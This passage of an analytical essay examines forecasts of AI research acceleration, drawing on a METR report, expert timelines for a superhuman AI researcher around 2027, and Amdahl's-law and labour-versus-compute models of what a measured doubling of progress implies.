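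Other forecasters had also expected less acceleration. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

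The update reports unanimous agreement that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The table shows the predictions from several of its methods.

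| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's contribution per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

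The last method gives the earliest date, partly because it includes the effect of further automation. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

Keeping only the simulated futures that were fast in 2026 selects for futures that are fast afterwards, and it can't reveal a limit that the model leaves out, such as the length of reasoning. Extending a trend has a similar weakness because it assumes that whatever limits research in 2027 was already limiting it in 2026. These problems don't show that the forecasts are too early, but they make the close agreement between most of the methods weaker support than it looks.

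Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He agrees that timelines should be shorter and would be surprised if, absent a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

O'Shei (2026) is more sceptical in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. He argues that engineers with AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but the experiment still needs time on a cluster, so the pressure shifts to hardware and to checking results. The measured doubling is some evidence against the strict version of this view, because Anthropic evidently got more progress out of faster work. It is weaker evidence against a version in which waiting for experiments matters more as the work gets faster.

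Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws this distinction for compute. If labour and compute were both strictly necessary, extra labour would hardly have helped, and progress wouldn't have doubled. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought simulation, takes the doubling as ruling out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. But he had always found it more plausible that a shortage of compute would become a problem later, and the doubling doesn't rule that out. He changed his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research a lot, but changed his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating only moderately. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion.

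### Why a doubling doesn't settle the question

Davidson's reasoning applies equally to serial speed. By Amdahl's law, two very different companies could both show a speed-up of 1.9.

| Share of the cycle that AI can speed up | Speed-up of that share today | Speed-up of the whole cycle today | Speed-up of the whole cycle if AI gets ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 times | 1.9 | 2.0 |
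| 95 percent | 2 times | 1.9 | 10.3 |

The company in the top row has almost reached its maximum, while the one in the bottom row has made little progress toward its own. If long reasoning kept AI from doing its share more than ten times as fast as people, the bottom company would eventually reach 6.9 instead of 10.3. A limit of 30 times wouldn't affect it in this example. Today, with AI doing its share only twice as fast as people, neither limit would affect the measurement.

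Cotra's method leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that software used to contribute half of progress, that labour and experiments are equally important, and that ideas don't get harder to find. An overall speed-up of m then requires labour to rise by a factor of

(2m − 1)²

METR's estimate that overall progress is 1.9 times the old rate corresponds to a gain in labour of about 8 times, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to gains of 4 to 21 times. If slow reasoning capped the gain in labour at 10 times, overall progress could never exceed 2.1 times the old rate, and Anthropic might already be close to that limit. A cap of 30 times would allow overall progress of 3.2 times the old rate. METR's estimate is compatible with either cap, or with no cap at all.

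As long as researchers still choose the most important experiments and AIs do shorter tasks in between, long reasoning may add little delay, because the work has to wait for human decisions anyway. Reasoning that lasts a week would delay research most when AIs make those choices themselves, and METR found that they can't yet do the most important work alone.

A cap of 30 on the gain in research labour might become visible in mid-2027. If the gain is 10 in November 2026 and grows at the rate Kokotajlo assumed in August for software engineers, it would reach 30 about eight months later. Progress would then level off at around three times the old rate, but a shortage of computing for experiments could produce the same pattern. AI companies could distinguish the two causes by recording how long each experiment waits for a chain of reasoning to finish and how long it waits for chips.
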